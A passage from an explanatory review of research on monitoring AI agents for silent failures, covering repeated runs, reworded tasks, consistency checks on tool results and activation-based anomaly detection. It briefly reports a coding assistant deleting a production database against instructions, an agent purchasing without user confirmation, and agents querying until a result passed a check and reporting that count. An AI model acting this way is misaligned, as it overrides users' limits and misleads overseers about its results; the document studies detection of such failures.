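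Differences in arguments can matter even when two runs call the same tools in the same order. For example, one run might refund $68 and the other $686. Many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignored capital letters. A sensible monitor would ignore differences in search terms and compare amounts, recipients and dates exactly.

Runs can also disagree because the request is unclear. On deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the similarity of arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the clearer tasks. An alarm here may mean the agent should ask the user a question, even though no run made a mistake.

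### Rewording the task

Rewording a task can expose misreadings that exact repetition misses because the original wording reliably causes them, but it also introduces errors of its own. Gupta tested the effect of rewording on 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording. Their success rate fell to 88.1% when Gupta replaced words with synonyms, reordered the conditions, paraphrased the request and added irrelevant details or corrections.

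That fall matters for a monitor that pairs each original run with a reworded one. In 100 such pairs, about three would contain a failed original run. At least nine would contain a good original run and a failed reworded one, each causing a false alarm about the original. Even if the monitor caught all three failures, only about one alarm in four would be correct. Gentler rewordings or several reworded runs per task would improve this ratio, but Gupta did not measure either as a detector.

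In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) also changed the agent's environment. When they moved the descriptions of programming tasks into a simulated issue tracker, an agent built on the model Kimi-K2 solved only 25% of the tasks. It used its tools in similar proportions (0.93, where 1 means identical) but in a different order (0.55). A monitor that only counted tool calls would have detected little wrong. But the agent now had to consult the tracker before it could start, so the different order is not in itself evidence of error.

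In another test, they switched the required output from JSON to XML. The same agent produced malformed XML and its accuracy fell to 0.1%, although identical function calls worked in JSON. The comparison exposed a real weakness of the agent, but the original JSON runs could still have been correct. On a set of data-transformation tasks, the agents' outcomes hardly changed when Raj and colleagues altered the input tables, because the agents were consistently wrong. The researchers' measure of agreement between outcomes also uses pass/fail labels, so it cannot be used unchanged in deployment.

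de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, compared seven models on 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions. One version was the original. In the others, they paraphrased it, reordered its facts, lengthened or shortened it, set it in an academic or business context, or added a contrast with a different scenario. The models had no tools and answered each version once, so despite the title this is a test of reasoning in text.

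The study scored each solution by its similarity to a reference solution, using a small model to turn both texts into vectors and measuring the angle between them. It counted a response as stable if this score moved by less than 0.05 when the wording changed. Qwen3-30B was the most stable, at 79.6% of responses, but its average score was only 0.51. Hermes-4-70B had the highest average score, 0.67, and was stable in only 50.7% of cases. An operator who chose the most stable model would therefore not have got the highest-scoring answers. The score is crude, because a solution with one wrong number can still closely resemble the reference.

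The results of De Zarzà and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that larger models are more fragile. The larger Qwen3 model was less stable than the smaller one, but the larger gpt-oss model was stable in 64.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the smaller one. The paper's text nevertheless describes the larger gpt-oss model as less stable on several measures. The contrast version lowered every model's average score, but the researchers treat it as a stress test because it does not strictly preserve the problem's meaning. Because they collected only one answer per version, they cannot separate the effect of rewording from random variation.

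### Six questions about one satellite image

Disagreement can be more useful for detecting a gradual decline than for judging a single answer. *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) describes a monitor meant for satellites, where a sensor may deteriorate and nobody is available to check each image. The experiment used a small model that estimates how much of a thermal image is water, clouds, land and three other classes.

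The monitor puts the same request to the model in six different wordings and compares the answers for each class. For class a in image t, the disagreement is the root mean square of the differences between all 15 pairs of answers:

e_a(t) = √( (1/15) · Σ (p_i − p_j)² )

Here p_i is the share the model reports for wording i. If the model reports that water covers 20% of the image for five wordings and 50% for a sixth, five of the 15 pairs of answers differ by 30 percentage points, and the disagreement is √(5 · 900 / 15) ≈ 17 points. The model ran without random sampling, so any disagreement came from the wording.

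The monitor then adds up unusual disagreement over time. It expresses each value as z, the number of standard deviations above the average for clean images, and updates a running total C for each class:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − 0.25)

Ordinary values push the total back towards zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds 14.54. If disagreement stays 1.25 standard deviations above average, the total grows by one per image and the alarm comes at the fifteenth. Mousist chose the threshold by simulation on clean images, aiming for a 5% chance of any false alarm over the whole sequence. Setting the threshold required no labels, but it required a period when the sensor was known to be working properly.

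Mousist tested the monitor on 135 image sections, to which the experiment added increasingly strong stripes or, separately, increasing blur. The errors below are average differences from the true share, in percentage points, on clean images and at the strongest degradation:

| Class | Error with stripes | Alarm | Error with blur | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6.03 → 5.64 | No | 6.03 → 9.74 | Yes |
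| Clouds | 12.82 → 14.99 | No | 12.82 → 13.41 | Yes |
| Ice or snow | 2.68 → 20.31 | Yes | 2.68 → 2.45 | Yes |
| Land | 18.34 → 25.06 | Yes | 18.34 → 19.85 | Yes |
| Cloud shadow | 4.82 → 6.53 | Yes | 4.82 → 5.32 | Yes |
| Cloud shadow over water | 0.69 → 0.66 | No | 0.69 → 0.70 | No |

In seven of the eight cases with an alarm, the error had grown by the end. The monitor detected the largest increase, in ice and snow under stripes, at a fairly low level of interference. It missed the growing error for clouds under stripes and raised a false alarm for ice and snow under blur. In some of the other cases with an alarm, the error grew by less than one point, so an alarm is a poor guide to how much the error has grown.

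The monitor also cannot detect an error that was there from the start. The estimates for land were off by 18 points even on clean images, but the monitor treated the disagreement on those images as normal. Mousist warns that the monitor may not raise an alarm when all six answers share the same error, and that renewed agreement after an alarm would not prove that accuracy had recovered. The evidence is also narrow. The 135 sections overlap and come from only 15 scenes, and the experiment tested one small model, not an agent that acted on its estimates.

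### The cost of running a task again

Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. Mehta puts the price of running a HotpotQA question three times at $0.03 to $0.15. For 100,000 such questions a day, that is $3,000 to $15,000, two thirds of which pays for the two extra runs used for comparison. Longer tasks cost more, and on the programming tasks, runs averaged from 10 steps for GPT-5 to 82 for Gemini. Operators will probably want to reserve repeated runs for tasks where a mistake would be expensive.

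An agent often cannot safely repeat those tasks, because a second run could pay a refund or send an email twice. HotpotQA avoids this problem because it involves only reading. Comparing runs can also reveal a failure too late, since the first run may already have done the damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

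Repeated runs on a live system also interfere with one another. Mehta's statistics assume independent runs, but runs aren't independent if an earlier one changes the database that a later one uses. If the agent refunds a customer in the first run, it may find that refund in the second and refuse to issue another, which looks like disagreement although the agent acted sensibly both times. Or it may book the wrong flight in the first run, then find the booking in the second and report no problem.

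A sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the environment, avoids both problems. Each run starts from the same snapshot, the monitor compares the end states, and the harness changes the real system only if the end states match. This works well for files and databases that the operator controls. It cannot reproduce a customer's reply, a bank's decision or the sale of the last seat during the runs. Simulated tools can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. Yagubyan's tools always returned the same output for the same input, which Yagubyan notes may overstate consistency in real use.

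Another option is to compare plans. The harness lets the agent read real data but records every call that would change something instead of carrying it out. If three runs propose refunds of $686, $686 and $68, a person can investigate before any money moves. This takes less work than copying a whole system, but it covers only the part of the task that the agent can complete without seeing the result of a change. In Gupta's travel tasks, for example, an agent can place a hold on a flight before confirming the booking, and a plan doesn't show how the agent would react if the hold failed. None of these studies tested whether comparing plans detects failures.

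## How can the results of an agent's tools be checked against each other?

A monitor can check a tool by sending it further queries and testing whether the results are consistent with each other. Comparing repeated runs of the agent cannot expose a tool that returns the same wrong number every time, because each run uses the same tools.

In the earlier example, a catalogue ignores a misnamed filter. When an agent asks how many records meet conditions A and B, the catalogue ignores B and returns 120, the number of records that meet A, instead of the correct answer, 30. No one can detect this mistake from the reply alone, because a working catalogue in which all 120 records also met B would send the same reply.

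Extra queries can distinguish the two cases. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a harness that automatically sends these queries after each filtered count and determines what the agent may do with the result.

### The count identity

Every record that meets A either meets B or does not. If N is the count that the API returns, a correct API must therefore satisfy:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

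In the example, 30 + 90 = 120. An API that does not recognise the filter for B also ignores it in the negated query, so it returns 120 for all three queries. The counts for B and not-B then add up to 240 rather than 120. No catalogue could produce these three counts, so the API must have failed to answer at least one query as sent.

For a query F with several conditions C₁ to C_k, SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition:

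N(F) + N(F with Cᵢ negated) = N(F without Cᵢ)

This takes two extra queries per condition. An earlier version tested only the last condition, so it missed filters the API ignored elsewhere in the query. Stopping at the first violation detects the same faults and reduces the average number of extra queries on faulty results from 5.2 to 2.3.

The identity also exposes faults other than ignored filters. Suppose the catalogue has 400 records, 100 of which meet B:

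| What the API does | A and B | A and not B | Sum | A alone | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | 120 | No |
| Ignores B | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | Yes |
| Joins conditions with "or" | 190 | 330 | 520 | 120 | Yes |
| Reports at most 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Adds 1 to every count | 31 | 91 | 122 | 121 | Yes |
| Ignores the word "not" | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 | Yes, though 30 is right |
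| Accepts 12 near matches for B | 42 | 78 | 120 | 120 | No, though 42 is wrong |

An API that ignores "not" is faulty, but it still answers the agent's own question correctly, so the violation is a false alarm about the count. In the last row, the API might accept "tumor-adjacent" as a match for "tumor". Some records would then be in the wrong group, but the two groups would still add up to the total, so comparing the three queries can't detect this kind of fault.

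The identity assumes that every record clearly meets or fails each condition. If 10 of the 120 records leave the field for B blank, a database may count them in neither group, and the sum falls to 110 although nothing is wrong. The identity can also fail when an API estimates its totals or the data change between queries. It held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but 25 queries are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 10%.

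### Single filters, lists and parameter names

Some APIs don't support "not" in queries. For these, SilentGuard can change the value of a filter and repeat the query. If a search for human genes and a search for mouse genes return the same count, the API has probably ignored the organism filter. This value-swap check flagged 26 of 28 misnamed filters that real APIs had ignored.

When the answer is a list, the harness can check that every returned record meets the conditions, that no record appears twice and that the length matches the reported total. These checks can expose a record that does not belong, but they cannot identify a matching record that the API never returned.

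The parameter check compares the parameter names in a request with the API's published list and rejects an unknown name before sending the request. This catches misnamed filters and takes almost no computation. It misses errors when the name is valid but the value is malformed, or when the filter is part of a free-text search string.

Dip and colleagues read the documentation for 84 operations in 13 public APIs to see which checks would apply. The parameter check applied to all of them. The count identity applied to only 25, but at least one of the count identity, the value swap and the check of individual records applied to 61. Those 61 included all 43 search operations but only 5 of the 16 operations that look up a single item by its identifier.

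### Silent failures in public tools

Of the 15 research APIs that Dip and colleagues surveyed, 10 ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, returned 2,921,148 results with a misnamed filter and 4,225 with the documented one. Six of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested without an error. Three APIs ignored a filter because its value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. The parameter check cannot catch such typos, but the count identity or the value swap flagged all 15 queries that contained them and none of the 15 correctly spelled queries.

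OpenAlex, Crossref and openFDA returned errors for the misnamed filters, malformed values and oversized pages, so providers can prevent these failures. The survey used mistakes that the researchers judged plausible, so it shows how APIs respond to them but not how often agents make them.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* found problems that these checks would mostly miss. Manual review confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 scientific tools, including 52 in the APIs and 25 in the wrapper code between API and agent. The most common issue was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by search, filtering and ranking problems (20). The count identity suits filtering problems, but it would not reveal, for example, that the API of BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, leaves the organism blank for one model although the website displays it. The researchers selected tools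 with suspected failures, so these figures do not give a failure rate for scientific tools in general.

### Release, warn or withhold

If a result fails a check, SilentGuard repeats the call once and releases the new result if it passes. If the second result also fails, the next step depends on how certain the check is.

Exact checks, such as the count identity, hold for any API that applies its filters correctly, subject to the assumptions above. Learned checks are patterns in earlier good results, such as a price that was always positive, and a new result can break the pattern without being wrong. If a learned check held on n good examples, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as:

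1 / (n + 2)

For exact checks, it sets the rate to zero. The harness then follows three rules:

- If all checks pass, release the result.
- If a failed check has an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1%, withhold the suspect value.
- If only less certain checks fail, show the result with a warning.

A learned check needs 98 good examples to reach the 1% limit, and none in the experiments had more than 52. In practice, SilentGuard withheld results that failed exact checks and warned about results that failed learned ones.

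An agent could guess when a count is withheld, so the harness accepts a count as the final answer only if it passed the check. It rejects any other count twice and then answers that the count cannot be determined. The accepted count must also come from a query with at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Otherwise, the agent could drop condition B, obtain a valid count for A and report that instead.

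### Evidence, warnings and enforcement

For the main experiment, seven open models answered 36 counting questions about 400 synthetic records. The researchers inserted six types of fault, and each fault recurred on every call. They also compared SilentGuard with a judge that either saw or did not see the results of the extra queries. The judge's verdict was either advice to the agent or a decision that the harness enforced:

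| Method | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Judge without extra queries, advice only | 71.7% | 16.3% | 11.9% | 80.7% |
| Judge without extra queries, enforced | 70.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 83.7% |
| Judge with extra queries, advice only | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Judge with extra queries, enforced | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
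| Warning from the count check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to give no count | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

A judge helped only when it had the results of the extra queries and the harness enforced its verdict. When the verdict was only advice, agents still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the runs the judge flagged.

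Agents noticed at least some of the warnings. In a test with an earlier version of the count check, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on good results to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Agents seem to give a number by default even when they doubt it. Explicitly allowing them to say that the count could not be determined reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, but the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Giving the same permission without a check had almost no effect.

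The harness also has to hide the count that failed the check. In one variant, it accepted only checked counts but left the failed count visible. Wrong answers then averaged 8.8% and reached 24.8% for one model. In about half of these cases, the agent had tried other queries until one passed the check, then reported that count.

SilentGuard's gain in this experiment comes from abstaining. It gave no count in 95.8% of the faulted runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from the fault that ignores "not", since the agent's original count is usually right under that fault. SilentGuard prevented about five wrong answers for each correct one it lost, so abstaining is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

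Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, were also vulnerable. SilentGuard reduced their wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% on average. A warning reduced Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but Terra's fell only from 62.3% to 53.9%, and Luna's rose slightly. When the three models were told to run the count check themselves, only 4.5% of their answers to faulted tasks were wrong, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. The main frontier-model runs took place on an internal company platform whose logs the researchers cannot release.

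### Recovery on real APIs

Dip and colleagues tested SilentGuard on nine public APIs. They changed one filter name in each API's documentation and asked the seven open models to count records. SilentGuard reduced the share of wrong answers from 89.8% without a guard to 21.3%, and raised the share of correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%.

The parameter check accounted for nearly all of this improvement. It rejected the misnamed filter, and for some APIs the agent could then see the right name in the list of valid ones. Used alone, the check gave slightly better results than the whole system, with 21.0% wrong and 70.8% correct.

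In another test, the documentation gave the wrong date format for a valid filter in iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations. With the parameter check alone, all answers were wrong. SilentGuard, which could also repeat the query with a different date, reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but correct answers reached only 2.9% because the agent rarely worked out the right format. In four of the seven remaining errors, the total in the live database had changed slightly between the two queries, so the harness wrongly classified the filter as working.

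### New faults

Dip and colleagues fixed the design of SilentGuard and then wrote six new types of fault. They ran the harness without a model on 36 counting tasks for each type:

| Method | Wrong | Correct | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much smaller improvement than in the main experiment. All 53 remaining wrong answers came from two faults that can occur without violating the identity: matching word stems instead of exact terms, and counting some records twice. The harness withheld the count whenever SilentGuard's check detected a violation, but 43 of the withheld counts were right.

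Automatic repair recalculates a suspect count using other queries and releases the result if it passes its own test. On the original faults, it was much more useful than SilentGuard, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong. On the new faults, 49 of its repairs were wrong but labelled as having passed verification, so a user could not tell them from correct answers. An operator who knows the likely faults might accept that risk.

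The researchers also built an API that adjusts all its answers so that the identity still holds. The full count check flagged only 2.8% of its wrong results, and testing the conditions in random order did not help. Such an API is unlikely to arise by accident, but it shows that the check depends on a source whose wrong answers are not consistent with each other.

### Contracts learned from good runs

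Many tools do not return counts, so a harness needs other ways to spot a bad result. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derive rules that they call contracts from earlier fault-free runs or from public descriptions of a tool's data. A contract might require that:

- a flight number in the reply matches the one in the request;
- a price is positive;
- an order status is one of the values seen before;
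- an arrival date does not precede the departure date;
- two numbers have the same linear relation as in earlier results.

A contract must hold in every fault-free example and be supported by a minimum number of examples. For instance, the monitor needs at least three samples to learn that a number is always positive and at least four to learn a linear relation. Setup takes less than two seconds and needs no model calls, but it requires fault-free runs.

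When a result breaks a contract, the monitor leaves the result visible and attaches a notice listing the broken rule and alternative tools. For example, if a weather tool returns text instead of a whole number, the monitor reports the mismatch and suggests a second weather tool. The agent can ignore the notice.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step workflows with inserted tool failures. Four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families each attempted 80 difficult workflows, all with silent faults. With the monitor's notices, the models completed 90 of 320 runs (28.1%), up from 35 (10.9%) without them. The notices turned 62 failed runs into successes and 7 successful runs into failures.

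In a separate audit, the contracts flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of good tool results. An earlier detector that checked only for the expected fields and types flagged 55% of faults and 18% of good results. Even at a rate of 1.39%, false notices accumulate over a workflow with many calls, and 14 of 114 fault-free runs received at least one. The notices led five runs to succeed that would otherwise have failed, and five to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

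Detection fell sharply on faults that the contracts had no rules for. Someone who had not seen the contracts wrote eight fault types based on incidents in Wu's production system. The monitor detected 46.1% of these faults with one model and 45.3% with another. With the first model, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 in text that still looked plausible after corruption. It caught none of the eight truncated results and 3 of 10 cases in which an error page appeared as ordinary content. The notices did not change the number of completed tasks for either model.

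Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran the contracts on recorded replies from 427 public tools, and 0.80% of the replies broke a contract. One of these replies was marked as successful but contained an error message about an invalid airport code. They did not check how many of the flagged replies were real failures, so the 0.80% is neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

### When a warning helps

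Warnings left 70.1% of answers wrong in the study by Dip and colleagues, while notices more than doubled the completion rate in the study by Panthi and Abdelfattah. The results seem to differ because the notices also listed alternative tools. A further experiment showed that this list mattered more than the warning.

In that experiment, two models each attempted 57 faulted workflows. They completed 29 of the 114 runs without notices, 30 with a general warning on every tool result, and 43 when that warning also listed the alternative tools. A warning alone was therefore about as ineffective as in the study by Dip and colleagues.

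It is also unclear how much of the gain came from detecting faults, because the agents improved even when the harness attached the list to every result, good or bad. In a related test, agents completed 33 of 114 runs when the harness attached a warning and the list to the suspect result, and 32 of 114 when it attached them to the next good result. These samples could miss differences of up to about 18 percentage points, but agents on ToolMaze probably benefited mainly from learning which other tools they could try. Detection still reduced the number of warnings per model from about 600 to between 80 and 91.

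Alternative tools help only if they can supply the right result. On ToolMaze, another tool can often do the same step, and half the silent faults affect only the first call. In the counting tasks, the fault recurred on every call. For these tasks, Dip and colleagues also tried a warning that named recovery tools. Wrong answers fell to 37.2%, but correct answers also fell, from 14.1% with the plain warning to 9.8%, and the agents more often gave no count.

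Detection also depends on the type of fault. A negative price breaks a learned contract, but a wrong count often doesn't, because it is usually still a positive whole number. When Dip and colleagues applied the Outcome Monitors method to their counting tasks, it flagged 6.2% of fault-free runs but only 3.5% of faulted ones, so enforcing its verdicts still left 70.9% of answers wrong.

The two main results also measure different things. Panthi and Abdelfattah counted completed workflows, so an agent that stops and reports a problem is scored as a failure, just like one that reports a false result. Dip and colleagues counted wrong answers, so stopping counts as an improvement. An operator might want both approaches, using alternative tools where they exist and enforcement where an exact check has failed.

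### Asking the same source again

An agent that doubts a result may repeat the query. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) studies when this works. In its benchmark, ToxicBench, a program intercepts a correct tool result and changes it before the agent reads it. For example, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue and receives the right amount with the wrong store's name. The original table is unchanged, so the right answer is still available. On 118 tasks, such changes reduced the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points across three agent frameworks.

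When the program changed only one result, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 89% of tasks with one attempt and in all of them when it made a second attempt and returned the second answer. Telling the agent to verify its first answer gave no clear advantage over an ordinary second attempt. The fault had usually disappeared by the second attempt, so the agent could read the correct data.

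Tao and Yin isolated this effect with 24 tasks on three public tables. In each case, they corrupted the first result, then had the agent either start again or review its earlier work. With clean data at the second stage, the agent was right in 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews. With corrupted data, it was right in none of the 48 fresh attempts and none of the 48 reviews. Recovery depended on the data the agent received, and hardly at all on whether it started again or reviewed its work.

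An agent can therefore check a result and still accept it when it is false. In 1,572 runs where the program could corrupt results repeatedly, Tao and Yin found 101 cases in which the agent made a relevant check and then gave the corrupted answer. In 78 of them, every relevant check had also returned corrupted data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but the researchers could automatically match that data to the right answer in only one case. Most of these cases therefore don't show that agents ignored a correction.

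Tao and Yin distinguish three ways to check a result, which are to make a fresh observation, use a different method or consult a different source. Running a second query is a fresh observation, and recomputing a total from the original rows is a different method, but both checks can fail if the underlying data are wrong. None of the benchmark's 133 original tasks offered a different source.

SilentGuard also queries the same API, but it sends different queries whose results must be consistent with each other. In the example at the start, repeating the original query would return 120 again and seem to confirm it. Querying for the records that do not meet B exposes the problem. On the counting tasks, sending every call twice left 74.4% of answers wrong, about the same as using no guard.

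### Wrong requests in the right format

Sometimes the tool works correctly but the agent has sent it the wrong request. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one detail in an agent's first tool call to another valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Every changed request still had the right format, so it would pass a schema check, which covers only fields and data types.

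Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. When the changed call ran without an error message, the rate rose by 44.7 percentage points. The agents used simulated tools and received no parameter descriptions, which partly explains why the error rate was high even without the change.

Linked queries would not reveal this mistake either, because the counts for Manchester are consistent with each other. Dip and colleagues found the same problem when they examined 60 wrong answers that SilentGuard had missed on real APIs. The count identity would have flagged only eight. In 38 cases, the agent had written a consistent query for something else, such as one that used plain words in place of a specific field. In the other 14, the agent had dropped the second of two conditions from the final query.

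Gurram also tested a monitor that applied simple rules to each run and withheld suspicious answers. It took about 7 microseconds per run and reduced the number of wrong answers, but withholding the same number of answers at random reduced it just as much. A monitor that withholds answers always reduces the number of wrong ones, so a useful monitor must also reduce the share of wrong answers among those it releases.

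SilentGuard passes this test on the faults in its main experiment. When a quarter of tool calls are faulty, agents without a guard answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of their answers are wrong. Agents with SilentGuard answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of their answers are wrong. Withholding answers at random to reach the same 67% would leave the error rate at 24.6% on average.

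## What does comparing a run with earlier successful runs catch?

A monitor can compare a whole run with past successful runs to look for failures in which every tool worked but the agent stopped too early. Checks on tool results cannot detect these omissions, which made up most of the failures that Naagarajan and Streif found on τ-bench. The comparison requires no second run or extra queries, so it also suits tasks that an agent cannot safely repeat, such as refunds.

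### From trusted runs to an alarm

Researchers call this one-class detection, because the monitor learns from only one class of examples, the good runs. It takes four steps:

1. Collect trusted runs and describe each with one or more numbers, such as how many steps it took.
2. Calculate the average and the spread of those numbers.
3. Score a new run by its distance from the average.
4. Set the threshold so that a chosen share of the trusted runs exceeds it, and flag any new run above it.

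Suppose that 100 trusted runs of a refund agent took eight steps on average, with a standard deviation of two. A new run with three steps is 2.5 standard deviations below that average. If the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor's threshold is the distance from the average that 10 of the 100 trusted runs exceed. If that distance is 1.7 standard deviations, the monitor flags the new run.

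The method needs examples of successful runs but not failed ones, and the chosen false-alarm rate holds only while new successful runs resemble those examples. A run's distance from the examples measures how unusual it is, not whether it failed. An agent can solve a rare problem correctly in an unusual way, or give a wrong answer after a typical run.

### Distance in the model's activations

Naagarajan and Streif's detector relies mainly on activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. At each step, the detector reads the activations of the model's last layer just before the agent acts. For Llama-3.1-8B, that gives 4,096 numbers per step. The step's score is its distance from the trusted average:

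z(t) = √( (1/d) · Σ ((h_j(t) − μ_j) / σ_j)² )

Here h_j(t) is the j-th of the d numbers at step t, and μ_j and σ_j are its mean and standard deviation over the steps of the trusted runs. An ordinary step scores about 1. If every number lies two standard deviations from its mean, the step scores 2.

Naagarajan and Streif score a run by its highest-scoring step, reasoning that a run is only as normal as its least normal step. They fixed this rule in advance, and it was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. Averaging the three highest step scores often worked better for arithmetic tasks, where a wrong answer seems to make several steps slightly abnormal.

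The detector can add two other signals. One records whether any tool call returned an error. The other measures how far the agent's text lies from the text of trusted runs, using a small language model that turns text into vectors. The combined score expresses each signal s in standard deviations from its trusted average and adds them with equal weight:

D = Σ (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

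The combined score gives each measurement equal weight, so a run that lies 2 standard deviations above the trusted average for activations, 1 above for tool errors and 0.5 below for text scores 2.5. Other weights might work better, but finding them would require failed runs. On a set of 165 runs, weights tuned with failure labels raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862. Naagarajan and Streif advise operators to expect 0.813, which they obtained by leaving each trusted run out of the reference when scoring it.

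### Results on 660 customer-service runs

For the main test, Llama-3.1-8B attempted τ-bench's airline and retail tasks while another open model played the customer. The result, part of a collection called SILENT-Bench, is a set of 660 runs, of which only 64 succeeded and could serve as trusted runs. The table gives the AUROC of each signal on its own:

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
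| Distance of activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated actions and text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Tool sequences unseen in trusted runs | 0.619 | – | – |
| Distance of text | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Activations did best, but on the airline tasks they were barely better than counting steps. Naagarajan and Streif found that the advantages of activations over transcript length and over text were statistically significant, but they report no significance test against step count.

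Looking for repetition worked less well because an agent that gives up early does not repeat its steps. Only 27% of the failed runs contained a repeated tool call or a repeated transition between tools, compared with 14% of the successful runs. Repetition can also be a poor sign of failure. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of how closely runs follow the tools that successful runs have in common, found that agents retried the same failed tool in about 47% of error events, both in runs that eventually succeeded and in runs that failed.

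The judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, used each transcript to classify the run as failed or not. It labeled 99% of the runs as failed. This was usually correct, since 90% of them had failed, but it did not help an operator choose which runs to look at. Naagarajan and Streif therefore ranked the runs by the probability that the judge assigned to its verdict. This probability averaged slightly higher for the good runs (0.955) than for the failed ones (0.937).

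The transcript may not show whether the run succeeded. τ-bench scores the final state of the database, and some of its tasks require no change, so a correct run can end with the same hand-off to a human as a run that omitted a required change. The result applies to one judge with one prompt and no access to the database, although Advani's tests of five judges on a related benchmark also produced no AUROC above 0.65.

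How well text distance worked depended heavily on which model played the customer. In a smaller test, text distance scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.547 when a local open model did, with everything else unchanged. Activations went from 0.781 to 0.810 with the same change. A text monitor that works well with simulated customers may therefore do much worse with real ones.

Many of these failures still leave some trace, such as a tool error. Naagarajan and Streif removed every run in which a tool had returned an error, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. On these runs, the activation-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). It was therefore only slightly better than chance at detecting failures without a tool error, which are the most clearly silent ones.

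### Long runs and hard tasks

A detector that scores failed runs higher than successful ones may only be measuring run length. Scoring a run by its highest-scoring step makes this likely, because a longer run has more chances to contain an unusual step even if nothing is wrong. If length explained the whole result, the operator could count steps instead of using the activations.

To control for transcript length, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line that predicts each run's score from the logarithm of its length, then subtracted that prediction from the score. This lowered the AUROC of activations from 0.787 to 0.679, removing more than a third of the detector's advantage over chance.

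A run's length partly reflects how hard the task is. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents and found that each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But successful runs were also longer on hard tasks. Among agents attempting the same task, those that solved it took slightly longer than those that failed.

A predictor can achieve a high AUROC from task difficulty alone, without any information about the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task a score of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Its AUROC within each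 task is 0.5, because it gives all runs of the same task the same score.

They found the same effect on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A difficulty score, based only on how often the agent failed the same task in its other attempts, reached a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and configuration. This is higher than the 0.787 for activations on τ-bench, even though the score uses nothing from the run being judged. The two figures can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different agents and tasks and the difficulty score needs labels that a deployment lacks. But the result shows that a high AUROC could come from task difficulty alone.

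SILENT-Bench has 660 runs, four attempts at each of 165 tasks, and Naagarajan and Streif did not compare good and failed attempts at the same task. When they score a run, they remove only that run from the reference, so other successful attempts at the same task can remain and make the run look more normal. Some of the 0.787 may therefore reflect differences in task difficulty, just as question difficulty explained part of Mehta's results.

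Activations can carry this kind of information. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted run length from the activations of two open models working on coding tasks, with R² up to 0.98. But classifiers trained on activations from the first ten turns or fewer barely distinguished good from failed runs of the same task, with average AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513. Naagarajan and Streif scored complete runs of a different kind, so their detector may use signs that appear only later in a run.

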